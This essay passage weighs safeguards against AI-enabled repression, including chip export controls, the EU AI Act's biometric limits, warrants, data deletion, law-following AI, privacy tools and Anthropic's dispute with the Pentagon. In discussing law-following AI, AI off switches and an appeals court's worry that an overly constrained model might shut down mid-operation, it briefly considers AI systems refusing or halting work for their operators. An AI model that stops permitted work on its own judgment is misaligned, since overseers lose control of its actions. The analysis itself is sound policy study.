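Peng Dehuai's letter did nothing to end the famine because nobody could make Mao act on it. Many safeguards against AI-empowered repression similarly depend on the ruler choosing to comply. A country's own laws restrain its government least where power is already unchecked, since a ruler who appoints the judges can ignore the laws whatever his motives.

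It helps to test each safeguard against three rulers. One is malign. Another sincerely believes that repression is right. The third means well, but someone worse will inherit his tools. These are rough judgements:

| Safeguard | Malign ruler | Sincere ruler | Well-meaning ruler with a worse successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Can delay advanced AI, but not basic surveillance | The same | Can deny the successor new chips, but not those already sold |
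| A lead for democracies | Protects other countries more than his own subjects | The same, but he may see it as a threat and race to catch up | Makes things worse if the successor governs the leading country |
| Bans and warrants | Little use once he controls the courts | Useful if independent courts decide what counts as a threat | Useful until the successor changes the law or the judges |
| Deleting records | He will keep them | He will probably keep them | Very useful for old records |
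| AI that refuses illegal orders | Little use if he writes the laws or trains the AI | The same | Slows the successor down |
| Privacy tools that people control themselves | Useful until he bans them | The same | Useful, especially if people already have them |
| Companies' refusals | Little use if a competitor will sell | The same | Useful if courts protect the company from punishment |

### Export controls

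Export controls don't need the consent of the government they are aimed at. In 2019 the United States blacklisted Xinjiang's police and eight Chinese technology companies over abuses in the region, so American firms need a licence to sell them parts. Since October 2022 it has also restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls blocking these sales perhaps the most important step against AI-enabled dictatorship. He argues that chips are the greatest bottleneck, that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in large numbers, and that extremely powerful AI will probably arrive within those years. Anthropic benefits from the controls because it competes with Chinese developers, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

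It is much stronger for advanced AI than for everyday surveillance. In the earlier example of a country of 100 million people, reading everyone's messages would mean processing about 31 million tokens a second. If one chip can run a small model at 10,000 tokens a second, about 3,100 chips would be enough. A country the size of China would need about 44,000, and China already has far more than that. Matching faces takes even less computing, and Sfera kept spreading across Russia after Nvidia and Intel said they had stopped shipping there.

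Chip controls could delay projects that need enormous computing power, such as training the strongest models or running millions of copies of them to do research and direct drones. These controls are therefore more likely to stop a regime from becoming permanent or dominating its neighbours than to save a protester from arrest. Controls on surveillance equipment do less, because Chinese companies already sell it around the world.

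The motives of a government targeted by chip export controls hardly matter, because it can't use chips it doesn't have. But the controls still depend on the exporting government's motives. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip the rules had previously blocked, in return for a 25% cut for the US government.

A government that is friendly when it buys chips can also turn hostile later. Amodei worries that undemocratic countries could seize large data centres from the companies that built them. Chips become outdated within a few years, so exporters could weaken such a government over time by refusing to replace them.

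### Keeping democracies ahead

Amodei also wants democracies to use AI to become strong enough to defend themselves against autocracies and contain them. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chip-making equipment, deny them to adversaries and defend one another. He thinks a country even three years behind in AI might be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

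Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. This is the part of the plan that best protects against a worse future government, because a government that used AI to repress its own people could lose access to chips even if it had taken control of the courts. But it is hard to see who would enforce the rule against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

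Critics object that the strategy speeds up a race. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* criticizes Amodei for treating the commercial race to build AI as a given when it is a choice. Barez and colleagues warn that work on resisting authoritarianism could become a pretext for economic and military competition. Fear of the other side can by itself start an arms race, as in the earlier example of two peaceful governments, and a coalition that openly seeks to dominate in AI gives its rivals good reason to be afraid.

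Amodei argues that AI will help to build better AI, so whoever gets ahead may stay ahead, and that should not be a dictatorship. This is a good argument if the race will happen anyway, but a weaker one if restraint by the leading companies and countries would slow everyone down. Nobody has good evidence on how China would respond to such restraint.

Another country's lead in AI does little to protect people who already live under a dictator. Amodei concedes that even if several powers had equally strong AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own population.

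He also concedes much of the case against trusting whoever leads in AI. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors to worry about, after the Chinese Communist Party, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that normally stop it from using its army and spies against its own people. He adds that some of those safeguards are already eroding. He writes that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", but somebody has to enforce that rule at home, and a lead over China does not help them do so.

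### The European Union's limits on biometric identification

The EU's AI Act applies to every member government, whatever its politics. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned several uses of AI, including some forms of social scoring, building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or camera footage, and predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of them. It also bans the police from using real-time biometric identification, such as live face recognition, in public places, with three exceptions:

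- searching for missing people and for victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

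These rules would have barred Moscow's police from scanning metro passengers for peaceful activists in 2022. The rules are less clear about the police's use of images to identify protesters after a rally in 2021. The Act regulates searches made after the event as "high-risk" but does not ban them. It also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, a clause that Barez and colleagues note is open to interpretation.

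The terrorism exception is a particular problem under a sincere ruler, who may believe that peaceful opponents are terrorists. Xinjiang's leaders apparently believed something close to this about large numbers of Uyghurs. The exception's scope therefore depends on how narrowly the judge applies it.

Enforcement also depends partly on the government's restraint. Regulators can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for breaking Article 5 of the EU AI Act, but each member state decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let the police use face recognition to identify people who attended. The European Commission can take a member state to the EU's court, which makes the Act stronger than a purely national law. But a government can take its country out of the EU, as Russia left the Council of Europe.

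### Warrants, deletion and separate databases

To get a warrant, the police have to convince a judge that they have grounds to suspect a particular person, so they can't search everyone's records to see who looks suspicious. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get records of where someone's phone has been. But as Ball points out, federal agencies can legally buy bulk data about Americans. Amodei wants Congress to close this loophole, because AI can now reveal far more from such data.

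Russia also requires a judge's warrant to intercept phone calls. But in *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that the security services had equipment to intercept calls directly and did not have to show the warrant to the phone company, so nobody outside the services could tell whether they had asked for one. India's Central Monitoring System also lets the government intercept messages without going through the provider, according to Barez and colleagues, so citizens have no way of knowing when it has done so.

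Deleting records has an advantage over requiring a warrant to search them, because a future government can't search records that no longer exist. Suppose someone attends one opposition meeting a month, and cameras recognize them each time. A new ruler will find 60 meetings if the state keeps the records for five years, but only one if it keeps them for 30 days. If the Dutch registers had never recorded religion, the German occupiers could not have used them to find Jews. But deletion can't protect anyone from what a new ruler records after taking office, and it relies on the present ruler to delete every copy.

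Sania and colleagues recommend strict limits on data sharing between agencies and on how long they keep data. Separate databases make a population harder to track because someone has to order merging them and engineers have to carry it out, which gives courts, journalists and the public time to object. But the executive can remove the separation. In March 2025 Trump ordered US agencies to share unclassified records more freely with one another, for the stated purpose of finding waste and fraud. A well-meaning government might connect databases for the same reason, and its successor would inherit them.

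### AI that refuses illegal orders

Soldiers in many countries have a duty to refuse orders that are clearly illegal. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose something similar for AI agents. Developers would design the agents to obey a broad set of laws and to refuse a user's illegal instructions. This would matter most when the user is a government. They fear the alternative, "AI henchmen" that would be loyal to their boss and break the law for him.

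Building AI systems to follow the law could make AI-enabled coups harder by restoring part of the check that is lost when machines replace human enforcers, who can refuse orders. Suppose a president loses an election and orders a drone army to disperse the crowds demanding that he leave. Drones built only to obey him would do it, but drones built to follow the law should refuse, at least if the courts have confirmed the result.

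Amodei similarly suggests that a judge or legal review panel might have an off switch for autonomous weapons, or that developers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight such as court orders and legislation. He would also ban all use of these weapons inside the United States, including by the police.

Requiring AI systems to follow the law is a weak safeguard because a ruler may control the law. Xinjiang's authorities ran detention camps for more than a year before they revised a regional regulation in October 2018 to authorize them. An AI system that followed local law might have refused to detain people in 2017 but detained them in 2019. Developers could train the system to put international law first, but Beijing is unlikely to have bought it, and any government that trains its own models can leave the restriction out.

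Law-following AI is most useful when a country installs it while its courts are still independent. A later government with worse intentions would have to change the law, capture the courts or retrain the AI, and each of these takes time and other people's help. That government might hide the retraining, however, so someone outside the executive would need to be able to inspect the AI.

### Privacy techniques

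Some engineers would rather make abuse technically difficult than forbid it. Differential privacy, for example, uses random noise to hide each person's contribution to a statistic. Suppose a government wants to know how many people attended a protest, and each person's phone flips a virtual coin before answering whether its owner was there. If it gets heads, it answers truthfully. If it gets tails, it flips again and answers yes for heads or no for tails.

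If 10% of people attended, about 30% of the phones will answer yes: 5% truthfully and 25% at random. The government can work backwards to the 10%. But only a quarter of the people whose phones answered yes were at the protest, so a yes is poor evidence against any of them. In general, a method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results $S$,

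$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy but less accurate statistics. In the example, a protester's phone sends "yes" 75% of the time and anyone else's phone sends it 25% of the time, so $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 75/25, or 3.

A ruler who only wanted to know how many people opposed him might like this method because it would give people less reason to lie. If he also wanted his opponents' names, he would ask the phone company for them instead.

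Barez and colleagues identify four gaps. Researchers have hardly measured whether anyone uses such safeguards. Some technical problems remain unsolved, such as training very large models privately without making them less accurate. Public agencies almost never turn the safeguards on by default. And authoritarian governments already have far more data and resources than the people resisting them.

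They want more research on privacy, on explanations that people could use to challenge AI decisions in court, and on tools for citizens, such as software that alters a picture of a face so that recognition systems fail. They accept that these tools could start an arms race and that determined authorities can collect data by force, outlaw the tools or ignore the evidence. But they argue that making surveillance even slightly less accurate makes repression harder, and they point to the encryption program PGP and the anonymous browsing network Tor as cheap tools that gave citizens more power.

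Tools that people control themselves, such as encrypted messaging or an AI model that runs on their own laptop, don't seem to depend on the ruler's motives, though he can punish people for having them, as the authorities did in Xinjiang. Governments that mean well also try to weaken these tools. Barez and colleagues describe a document from an EU expert group, leaked in 2024, whose 42 recommendations in effect called for back doors into encryption to help the police. A government with worse intentions could use the same back doors.

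### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also refuse to let a government use their AI in certain ways. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense asked to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, which it said violated fundamental rights, and fully autonomous weapons, for which it said AI was not yet reliable enough. The department's spokesman said it had no interest in either, and called mass surveillance of Americans illegal. The department objected to a contractor deciding what the military could do.

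The argument matters even if the department didn't want to do what Anthropic prohibited, because a lot depends on what is lawful. Amodei thinks the Constitution would probably let the government record every conversation in public places, and AI could now transcribe the recordings and use them to work out most citizens' loyalties. A brief by two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), described how much data the department and other agencies already collect, and the dangers of applying AI to it. The government could therefore honestly promise to obey the law and still do things that Anthropic would call mass surveillance.

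At the end of February, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that could expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. They also told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the defence department had relied on two laws.

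Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record justifying its actions "slim". Lin struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one designation, but the department could still choose another supplier.

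In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still going on in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive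 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The two courts disagreed about whether the government had retaliated, which also shows a difficulty for law-following AI. Judges can take months to settle what the law requires, while an AI controlling a drone may have only seconds to work it out.

The department has a reasonable point about control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may turn down the government's business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic is unelected, and a company that could switch off an army's software would itself have considerable unchecked power. Amodei himself includes AI companies among the actors to worry about.

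Losing a contract is very different from losing other customers as a punishment. Anthropic says its designation as a defense supply risk has cost it billions of dollars in business. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues in its petition that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If that is right, the next company will be less likely to refuse, including under a worse president.

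A company that wins in court still cannot stop a competitor from selling the government what it wants. Anthropic could at least sue, and it won one of its cases, because American courts can rule against the president. A Chinese company that refused to help the police in Xinjiang would have had no comparable protection.

The digital rights group EFF supported Anthropic in court but doesn't want privacy to depend on companies' choices. Its *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) calls on Congress to limit surveillance by statute, which could restrict the government no matter which company supplied the AI.
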